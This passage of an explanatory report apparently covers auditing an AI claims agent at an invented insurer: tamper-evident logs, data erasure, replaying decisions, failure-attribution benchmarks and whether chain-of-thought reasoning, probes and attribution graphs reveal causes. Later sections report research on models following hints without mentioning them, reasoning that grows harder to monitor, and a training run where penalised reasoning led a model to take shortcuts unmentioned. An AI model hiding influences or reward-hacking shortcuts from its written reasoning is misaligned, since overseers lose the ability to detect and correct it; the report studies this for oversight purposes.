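Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model supplier's copies of 708 calls and found that they matched the outside record exactly. An insurer could secure access to such copies by contract, which would give it evidence that its own staff can't alter.

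Approvals need an independent record as well. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The log shows only that someone's account was used to click a button in the agent's own interface. At the invented insurer, the claims system should record approvals, and each one should cover the exact amount and the hash of the letter. Otherwise the agent could change the letter after the handler approved it.

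The table shows which kinds of protection would expose five things that could go wrong with the invented claim.

| What happens | Hash chain held by the insurer | Root stamped outside | Second record outside the agent's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator changes "version 7" to "version 8" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it holds the original |
| The administrator also rebuilds the chain | No | Yes | Yes, if it holds the original |
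| The agent's software doesn't record the letter | No | No | Yes, if the letter service keeps its own log |
| The search index labels the old clause "version 8" | No | No | Only if it includes a hash of the clause |
| The agent reads the right clause and misapplies it | No | No | No |

The improvement in the fourth row takes little work. If the search service records a hash of each passage it returns, staff can compare that hash with the hash of the approved wording, whatever label the index gives the passage.

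### Personal data in the trace

A record this thorough is also a privacy risk. The trace of a motor claim may include a medical report, bank details, photographs of number plates, and the names of the other driver and witnesses, who never dealt with the insurer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, and it sets stricter conditions for health data. Wang and colleagues warn that limiting data in this way can make tampering harder to detect, because it may remove what a verifier would want to check.

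The conflict is smaller if the insurer minimises the data before the agent runs. An agent deciding on a hire car needs the policy, the dates and the bill, but not the medical report. If the software never gives it the report, the trace won't contain it, and the explanation loses nothing. Once the agent has received something, deleting it from the only record of the model's input would prevent an investigator from reproducing the decision.

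### Redaction and access

Redaction software looks for names, account numbers and other personal details and masks them. It can miss details it should mask or mask text it should leave alone. Error rates vary with the language, the type of document and the kind of detail, so a supplier's error rate for typed English letters may not hold for photographed German repair bills.

Even a low miss rate can leave many personal details unmasked. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim contains 50 personal details and the software has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It would mask everything in only about 61% of claims (0.99⁵⁰). Across 10,000 claims a month, about 3,950 would still contain at least one personal detail, with about 5,000 unmasked details in total. The insurer should therefore not treat the redacted copies as anonymous.

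Masking too much can destroy evidence. In the invented claim, the renewal date of 1 February 2026 determines which policy wording applies. A program that masks all dates would hide the one fact that shows the agent had the wrong clause. The insurer should check a sample of its own documents by hand to measure how often the program masks too much or too little.

It is safer to redact everyday copies and keep the exact original encrypted, so that a complaints handler can open it if the customer disputes the claim. The system should record each time someone opens the original, with the person's name and reason. The redacted copies will have different hashes from the original, so the log should store a hash for each and note the version of the redaction software.

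*Agent Flight Recorder* narrows access further by encrypting every entry with its own key. It derives each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master key. An auditor looking into three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. But anyone who obtains a batch key, perhaps through a court order, can decrypt every entry in the batch.

### Erasing data without breaking the log

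When the retention period ends, the insurer has to erase a customer's data. Deleting an entry would break a hash chain, and write-once storage might not allow deletion at all.

Both *aiAuthZ* and *Agent Flight Recorder* avoid this by storing the encrypted content outside the chain, which contains only hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool. When the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* clears the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry to the log recording the redaction. The chain still passes verification because its existing hashes haven't changed. The new entry also helps a later examiner distinguish planned erasure from a suspicious loss.

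Someone can work out short content from its hash by hashing guesses until one matches. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. The software should therefore add a long random number to each piece of content before hashing it, store that number with the content, and erase both together.

Copies are harder to erase, since encrypted content may survive in backups or locked storage. The usual solution is to destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable. However, *Agent Flight Recorder* derives each entry's key from a batch key, so anyone holding the batch key can recreate an entry's key after it is destroyed. Destroying the batch key would also erase other customers' data.

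The invented insurer would do better with an independent random key for each claim. Over 46 months, it would need about 460,000 keys, which would take up only 15 MB at 32 bytes each. It would still have to keep the keys out of permanent backups, or someone could restore keys it had destroyed.

It is less certain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. *aiAuthZ* presents erasure and an unbroken audit history as compatible. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious and do not claim that destroying a key is legally sufficient. They say this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether anyone can link the remaining data to a person.

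The last condition is difficult for an insurer to meet. Suppose the content of the hire car trace is gone, but the chain still shows that the agent sent a letter at 14:21 on 10 March under a claim number. If the claims system still connects that number to the customer, the entry is probably still personal data. Someone might also have kept a copy of the key, or might later break the encryption.

The cautious approach is to delete the encrypted content as well as the key wherever the storage allows it, and to use write-once storage only for the hashes. The chain should use random identifiers instead of claim numbers, and the insurer should delete the list linking them to customers when it erases the content. While a dispute is open, the insurer can usually keep the data, because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims. The insurer should suspend the deletion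 schedule for a disputed claim and record who suspended it, since a hash can show that a lost document existed but can't restore it.

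## Reconstructing a decision and finding its cause

Even if the insurer in the invented claim can prove that its trace is complete and unaltered, the trace records only the order of events. It lists the search that returned version 7 of the hire car clause, then the check of the repair price, then the refusal. A reader would attribute the refusal to the search rather than the later price check, but would be inferring this from the wording of the clause.

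Other explanations fit the same order. The agent's instructions might tell it to refuse any item it isn't sure about, or the hire company's invoice might show dates that don't match the repair.

### What the agent used and what made a difference

A provenance graph records how the parts of a run relate to each other, beyond their order. In the version that Wang and colleagues propose for agents, some nodes are pieces of content, such as a clause or a letter, and others are events, such as a search. Each event has a time, but one event coming after another does not create a link. A link needs a specific relation, and there are nine kinds. Four of them matter most for the hire car:

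| Relation | Question about the invented claim | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Was version 7 in the text sent to the model? | Read the trace |
| Depend on | Would the agent have acted differently without it? | Change it and run the decision again |
| Support | Does the clause, as worded, justify the refusal? | Compare the clause with the letter |
| Invalidate | Had another wording replaced it for this customer? | Check the policy register and the renewal date |

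The answers can differ for the same document. The model used the repair price, but the refusal of the hire car probably did not depend on it. Version 7 supports the refusal because it excludes hire cars, but version 8 invalidates version 7 for this customer. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

Each link in the graph also has an origin. The agent's software records some links as they happen, and Wang and colleagues call these instrumented. A person or a model works out inferred links afterwards. Declared links are the agent's own assertions, such as the letter's citation of the clause, and they are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that had no effect on its output. (The same caution applies to its written reasoning, which the next section covers.)

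Dependence always has to be inferred, however detailed the log is. Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies that want auditable agents to keep logging at the step level and spend the rest of the budget on replay tools and a procedure for judging support. Recording every token would not provide either of these. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain of relations, so there is little evidence on how accurately software can build such a graph.

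### LEDGER's links from claims to evidence

Building a graph by hand would be slow for a long run. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that drafts one for a human reviewer while the agent works. The graph's bottom layer holds the original messages, tool calls and results. A language model groups these into units of work, groups those units into phases such as inspection and validation, and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer starts from a claim in the agent's final answer and follows the links back to a file or a command's output.

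Kim and colleagues tried it on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and its first script failed because a software package was missing. The graph connected that failure to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and plot behind the reported result.

In the other case, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. After the function passed its tests, the agent looked up how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and tested again. Its final message mentioned one passing test run. The graph showed the two rounds separately, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

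These are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures or user study, so it is unknown whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors or find them faster. They also warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the original records stay visible underneath.

In the invented claim, a claims handler could quickly trace the sentence "your policy does not cover hire cars" to version 7. The "supports" link between them would be correct, and on its own it would make the refusal look sound. The lack of a link between the clause and the customer's renewal date would be more informative, because it would show that no step had checked one against the other.

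### Replaying the decision

To find out whether the refusal depended on the old wording, the insurer has to run the decision again. For the hire car, the procedure would be:

1. **Restore the versions.** Load the model, settings, instructions, tool descriptions and agent software from release 12, using the stamp in the trace.
2. **Restore the input.** Rebuild the text exactly as it stood when the search result arrived, and compare its hash or its token count with the recorded one.
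3. **Substitute the recorded tool results.** When the agent asks for the repair price, the replay software returns the answer from 10 March and does not query today's database. It must also intercept payments and letters, or the test will send real ones.
4. **Fix the measure.** Before the first rerun, write down what counts as a refusal, for example any request for a letter that refuses part of the hire car.
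5. **Run it many times unchanged.** If the agent rarely refuses, either the restoration is faulty or the original refusal was unusual.
6. **Change one input.** Replace version 7 with version 8, leave everything else alone and run it the same number of times. Mixing the two sets in random order prevents a change at the supplier halfway through from affecting only one of them.
7. **Compare the shares of refusals.**

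The clause has to be replaced where it entered the run. By the last model call, the accumulated text may include a remark by the model that hire cars are excluded. Replacing the clause only in that call would leave the remark in place and give the model two conflicting statements. The agent should therefore rerun every step after the search.

That complicates the third step, because a rerun may make a request that the original run didn't, and no response to it will have been recorded. The insurer can run the request against a copy of the database restored to 10 March, or stop the run and count it separately, but the replay software shouldn't return a made-up response.

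Restoring a run can also fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replayed a coding agent's runs by executing its recorded commands again in a fresh copy of its environment. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. They dropped a run at the first mismatch, which left 70 of 94 runs (74%). The other 24 had printed values that change from one execution to the next. An insurer that substitutes recorded results avoids much of this problem, but it should make the same comparison and report any run it cannot restore.

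### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

One rerun proves little, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%, and at a setting of zero the software picks the token with the highest score.

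Even then the text can vary, because rounding makes the scores depend slightly on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4 after each addition and rounds it to 100 both times, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to the way servers process different customers' requests together in batches. The size of a batch affects how the server splits up the additions, so the reply to one request depends partly on how many others arrive at the same time. The researchers sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

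Their remedy, batch-invariant inference, makes the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out the same, but the method is slower. In a test with a smaller model, a set of replies that normally took 26 seconds took 42, or about 60% longer, and an unoptimised version took 55. Later software may be faster. An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines could use this method for replays and the faster one for daily work. An insurer that rents a model depends on its supplier to offer the option.

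Exact repeatability is also limited evidence. If every rerun is identical, 50 reruns provide no more information than one, and a stray space in the input might still have changed the result. The insurer would need to vary something that should not affect the decision, such as the order of two unrelated documents, to learn whether the refusal is stable.

### When the supplier has withdrawn the model

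The hire car customer can sue until the end of 2029, and the supplier may well retire the model before then. If it does, the insurer can no longer test the agent that made the decision.

Running the saved input through the successor model would test a different system. In Shen and colleagues' study, two models from the same family, given the same coding tasks and surrounding software, succeeded in 68% and 34% of their runs. If the successor also refused the hire car under version 7 and paid under version 8, the explanation would be more plausible, but the insurer should report this as a result about the successor.

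It is better to run replays before the supplier retires the model. When the supplier announces a retirement date, the insurer can list its open disputes, run the replays for them, and store the results with the traces. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and continue access for a period. If the model is open, the insurer can archive its files, but it also needs the software that ran them and suitable hardware to replay decisions later.

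### Fifty reruns with each wording

Suppose the insurer runs the test while the model is still available. With version 7 the agent refuses the hire car in 48 of 50 reruns, and with version 8 in 3 of 50. These figures, like the claim, are invented. The difference is:

48/50 − 3/50 = 0.96 − 0.06 = 0.90, or 90 percentage points

Another 100 reruns would give slightly different numbers. The standard error measures how much:

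√(0.96 × 0.04 / 50 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 50) ≈ 0.044

The difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval of 81 to 99 percentage points. This formula is least accurate when shares are close to 0% or 100%, as they are here. A more careful method, which combines separate Wilson intervals for the two shares, gives roughly 76 to 95 points, so the wording had a large effect by either method.

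The result also shows how likely it is that the old wording caused the customer's refusal on 10 March. Of 100 runs with the old wording, about 96 would end in a refusal. At most about 6 of those would also have ended in a refusal with the current wording, so the old wording would have caused at least 90 of the 96 refusals, or 94%. The old wording therefore very probably caused the customer's refusal, though the insurer can't be certain.

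Detecting a smaller effect would take more reruns. In the worst case, where both shares are near 50%, 50 reruns of each version give an interval of about 20 points either way for the difference between them, and halving that interval takes 200 reruns of each. If each rerun takes two model calls of 15,000 tokens, the 100 reruns in the hire car test use 3 million tokens. Testing all 10,000 monthly claims this way would use 30 billion, so the insurer should keep replay for disputes and a small sample of other decisions.

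The three refusals under version 8 suggest that about 6% of customers in the same position might still lose their hire car payment after the insurer repairs the search. With only 50 reruns, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Staff should read those three runs to see whether the agent misread the clause or relied on something else.

Version 8 may also differ from version 7 in more than the sentence about hire cars. It might be shorter or in plainer language. As a control, the insurer could reword version 7 without changing its meaning. If the agent still refuses about 96% of the time, the refusals probably depend on the clause's meaning rather than its phrasing. The insurer could then swap single sentences to find which one changes the decision.

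Two inputs can also cause a refusal together. If the instructions told the agent to refuse anything not clearly covered, removing that line might also reduce refusals under version 7. The old wording would still be a cause, but the insurer would need to fix the instructions too, and it would learn this only by testing them as well.

The replay can't show why the search returned version 7, because it supplies the search result instead of running the search. To find the cause, engineers have to run the search against the index as it stood on 10 March, with and without a filter on the customer's renewal date.

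### Finding the faulty step by reading the trace

The insurer knew where to look because a comparison with its register had flagged version 7. An investigator may face a run of several hundred steps with no such flag. Researchers have tested how well people and language models can read the record of a run and find the step that went wrong.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure drawn from more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems. Poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm in these systems as errors by individual models. The list helps a company count its failures by type, but it doesn't locate the fault in a particular run. Wang and colleagues report that TRAIL, a set of traces annotated by people, links errors to steps and components.

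Much of the later work uses Who&When, a benchmark introduced in the 2025 paper "Which agent causes task failures and when?" It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, averaging 22 steps. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The shorter runs were made by software and the longer ones by hand.

*AgenTracer* trains a small model for this task. To get enough examples, it changes and replays failed runs to see which changes make them succeed, and it inserts faults into successful runs. The training used about 2,500 annotated failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *FALAT* (2026) instead traces the dependencies between decisions, tool results and messages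 back to a likely source, and improved on AgenTracer by 8.7 points on the short runs and 5.2 on the long ones. Larger models were not consistently more accurate in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), where a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the short runs than one with 0.5 billion.

Two newer benchmarks use failures that arose naturally in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software repair, computer use and science, had people mark the first mistake in each, and released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called Traverse. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Annotators looked for the earliest decisive error that went unrepaired, and a median of 48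 steps followed it. The paper's own method retrieves suspicious steps from the log and then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction.

| Runs | Who or what searched for the step | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% |
| Who&When, short runs | *FALAT* | 46.0% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 18.9% |
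| Who&When, long runs | *FALAT* | 29.1% |
| Traverse, software repair | Best of six leading models | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | Best of six leading models | 32.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, all runs | Best existing method, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.2% |
| LongRCA Bench, all runs | Zhang and colleagues' method, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | The same method, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% |
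| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | The same method, with Kimi K3 | 31.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the definitions of a fault differ. On the subset of 200 runs, the same method with DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 27.0%, so the stronger models added only three to five points. Rahman and colleagues did better by training a small verifier, Scout, with 4 billion parameters. It located failures more accurately than the leading models and also worked on scientific tasks not seen in training.

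People also disagree about which step was faulty. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators read the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. Rahman and colleagues report much better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their runs were mostly shorter, and a "first mistake" may be easier to identify than a "decisive error". An insurer should have at least two people examine a disputed run separately and should record where they differ.

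### Errors that researchers plant

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so some researchers create failures whose source they know. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step and injects an error there. This has produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known faulty step.

Planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, a side effect of the injection. A rule that always picks the last step with any reasoning was therefore 99.7% accurate, although it ignores the content of the runs. GPT-4.1 read the runs and was 58.8% accurate.

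Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. Much of the training had taught the trained models where the reasoning stops.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted and natural errors. On the full set, a simple program that looks only at the words of one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. On the natural errors alone, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the program found 20.0%. An insurer choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore ask for its results on natural failures, and preferably test it on old claims whose faults the insurer has already confirmed by replay.

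### Finding the faulty step by running the agent again

All of these scores measure agreement with a label, and the label may be wrong. Shen and colleagues tested labels against the agent's behaviour. They restarted a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs and counted how often it then succeeded. If V(hₜ) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

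A large loss marks a step that damaged the run. Four OpenAI models were each asked to name the first mistake in 47 failed runs measured this way, with an average of 331 restarts per run. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. At about two-thirds of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. A human annotator labelled 30 of the runs and identified the decisive step in two of them.

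In 26 answers the models found no mistake. Of the 162 steps they named, 67 came before the step with the largest loss and 88 after it. Few of the named steps matched the first visible error either. Two of the four models also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. The largest loss tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. The agent was only reading something at 81% of these steps, close to the 75% rate for all steps. In the four runs that Shen and colleagues examined step by step, the agent had usually adopted a wrong idea of the problem at that point.

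The study covers two agents built on models from one family and one set of programming tasks, with a single human annotator. Its measurements are also noisy. In simulations, the full procedure identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time, partly because many runs have no such step. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. Rahman and colleagues also found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

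*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible causes, and that models do considerably better when the scoring allows for this. This is one reason to distrust benchmarks with a single right answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the earliest point at which a run went off course from the step that would have saved the run if corrected. An investigator should decide which of the two to look for before opening the trace.

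Restarting the agent would also have missed the fault in the invented claim. If the index returned version 7 every time, the agent's chance of paying correctly would have been about 4% both before and after the search, with no drop to identify the search as the faulty step. Restarts expose poor choices by the agent, but finding a fault in its surroundings that recurs on every run requires changing those surroundings, as the insurer did by swapping the clause.

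For a disputed claim, the insurer should therefore begin with the easiest check, comparing the versions and limits in the trace with those in the register. It can then replace any input that looks wrong and measure the effect. A language model that reads the trace may suggest other inputs to test, but its answer is a guess until a replay confirms it. Such guesses may not save much work. In a simulation by Shen and colleagues, a search that tried a model's suggestion first needed 255 restarts per run instead of 276 and was no more accurate.

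## Whether stated reasons and internal activity explain the decision

A replay needs a working copy of the model and many reruns, so an insurer might prefer to look for the cause of a refusal in what the agent wrote before it acted. Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or request a tool. Suppose the trace of the invented motor claim includes this text, dated 10 March 2026: "The policy excludes hire cars. Refuse the €450."

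This stated reasoning is right about the cause, but the insurer knows that only from the replay. The agent could have written the same two sentences if something else had caused the decision, such as a handler's note calling the customer difficult. The insurer needs to know how faithful the reasoning is, meaning how accurately it reports what caused the decision.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

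Researchers can measure faithfulness if they know what influenced an answer, which is easiest when they add the influence themselves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

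Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with 498 questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning openly relies on the hint.

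Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the judge found that the model acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young also scored the same answers with a looser method that counted any telltale word, such as "professor", as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

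| What the hint told the model | Judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

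In the row about the professor, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. A claims handler who sees a clause cited in an agent's reasoning therefore can't assume that the agent relied on it.

The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the gap. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence from the hint to report.

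Influences that look like legitimate help, such as a superseded policy clause or a colleague's note about a similar claim, may be the hardest to catch. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Newer models also tend to mention wrong hints more readily than correct ones.

If the reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that is some evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose, for illustration, that a handler's note had an even chance of affecting a refusal, and that the reasoning mentions such an influence 70% of the time when it exists and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the chance that the note mattered falls from 50% to 23% (0.15/0.65). At the 35.5% rate in the table's first row, the chance falls only to 39%.

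Models disclose even less in the text that customers see. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An insurer should therefore store the reasoning, where the supplier provides it, as well as the letter. A supplier's summary of the reasoning is a weaker substitute because it can omit a crucial sentence.

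Another test needs no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory yes-or-no questions and justify it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better than others, though not perfectly. The insurer could ask its agent whether the clause covers the hire car and, in a separate run, whether the clause excludes it. If the agent answered yes both times, that would show that something other than the clause was influencing its answers.

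### Incomplete or false

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that stated reasoning should not count as an explanation of how a model works, because a model can reach its answer by a shortcut and still produce text that looks like a derivation. About a quarter of the papers it examined treated stated reasoning as a way to interpret models. The share was higher in some fields where errors can cause serious harm, including medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

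*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A language model carries out a huge number of calculations in parallel, so any readable text has to leave most of them out. In the paper's tests on Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, many of the passages that a hint test had marked unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. When the researchers allowed more tokens, the models mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

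The distinction is fair, but it helps researchers more than insurers. If an agent's reasoning cites the clause but omits a remark about the customer's nationality that also affected the result, the insurer has still discriminated, even though the account is merely incomplete.

The same paper shows that a hint can change an answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. Its method, causal mediation analysis, separates an influence that passes through the text from one that bypasses it. For the hire car, the insurer could put the reasoning from one run into another and count the refusals. These figures are invented:

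| Clause in the input | Reasoning inserted | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 (old) | From a run with version 7 | 48 |
| Version 8 (current) | From a run with version 7 | 30 |
| Version 8 (current) | From a run with version 8 | 3 |

The old wording raises refusals by 90 percentage points. Changing only the clause accounts for (48 − 30)/50, or 36 points, and changing only the reasoning accounts for (30 − 3)/50, or 54 points. So more than half of the effect passes through the written reasoning, and the rest bypasses it. The split could differ if the insurer changed the reasoning first, and the test works only with models that accept inserted reasoning, which many suppliers don't allow.

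### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model's written reasoning can be useful for catching problems even when it explains the decision poorly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggest that the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks with many steps or a lot to remember.

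A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a task needs more sequential steps than that limit allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, or it will fail. A hint such as "the answer is C" takes no work to follow, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. If the model has to decode the hint through several calculations, the calculations tend to appear in the text. In experiments with hints that needed this kind of decoding, models rarely managed to follow them without revealing it in the text.

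The claims agent's written reasoning is therefore most useful when a task takes many steps, such as matching 14 invoices against three sets of repair dates. Refusing a hire car because a clause excludes it takes only one step. The agent could do that without writing any reasoning, so the text is weak evidence of how it reached the decision that the customer disputes.

The insurer can check how much its agent depends on written reasoning by turning it off, if the supplier allows it, and rerunning old claims. If the refusals hardly change, the agent didn't need the written reasoning to reach them, although that reasoning may still have influenced the original run.

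It should repeat the check with each new model, because models are getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

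### Penalising what the model writes

Training can also make the text less informative. Developers often penalise a model in training for shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

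Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for example from 1,000 to 1,260, the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. However, the run was small and did not produce any released model.

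Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same rule makes sense for an insurer that trains its own agent. If the agent mentions a customer's age in some runs where age should not matter, penalising those runs may teach it to stop mentioning age while age still influences its decisions. The insurer should instead correct the decisions or keep age out of the input.

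Instructions may have a similar effect in some models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well a model can control its written reasoning. An insurer that tells such a model to keep its reasoning "professional" could lose remarks that an investigator would want to read.

### Probes

Another approach is to examine the model's calculations instead of its text. A language model processes each token in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as activations.

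A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to estimate whether some condition holds, for instance whether the model has just read a clause that excludes hire cars. To build one, an engineer runs the model on a few hundred labelled clauses, saves the activations h from one layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the condition holds. Suppose a toy model has two activations, h = (2, −1), and the fitted values are w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82.

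Engineers validate a probe on examples they didn't use to build it, preferably from different documents. They can also fit a second probe to randomly shuffled labels. If the second probe does nearly as well on its training examples as the first does on its own, the first may have memorised its examples. Comparing the first probe with a classifier that uses only the text shows whether the activations add anything.

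But an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. A probe might detect that the customer drives an old car even if the car's age had no effect on the hire car decision. To test whether the model used the information, an engineer has to change the activations along the direction w and see whether the refusals stop.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show how a model gets from a particular input to a particular output token. They first train a substitute for parts of the model, built from units that mostly correspond to recognisable concepts. For one input, they then calculate how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the output. They prune the resulting graph until a person can read it.

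In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed units for "Texas" between the question and the answer, "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with activity for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

The method has also shown a model wrongly describing its own calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

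For the hire car, an engineer could draw the graph for the token at which the reply turned towards refusal, but would still have to repeat the intervention, because the graph describes the substitute and the original may work differently. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were far shorter than the 17,000 tokens of an insurance claim.

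### Turning activations into text

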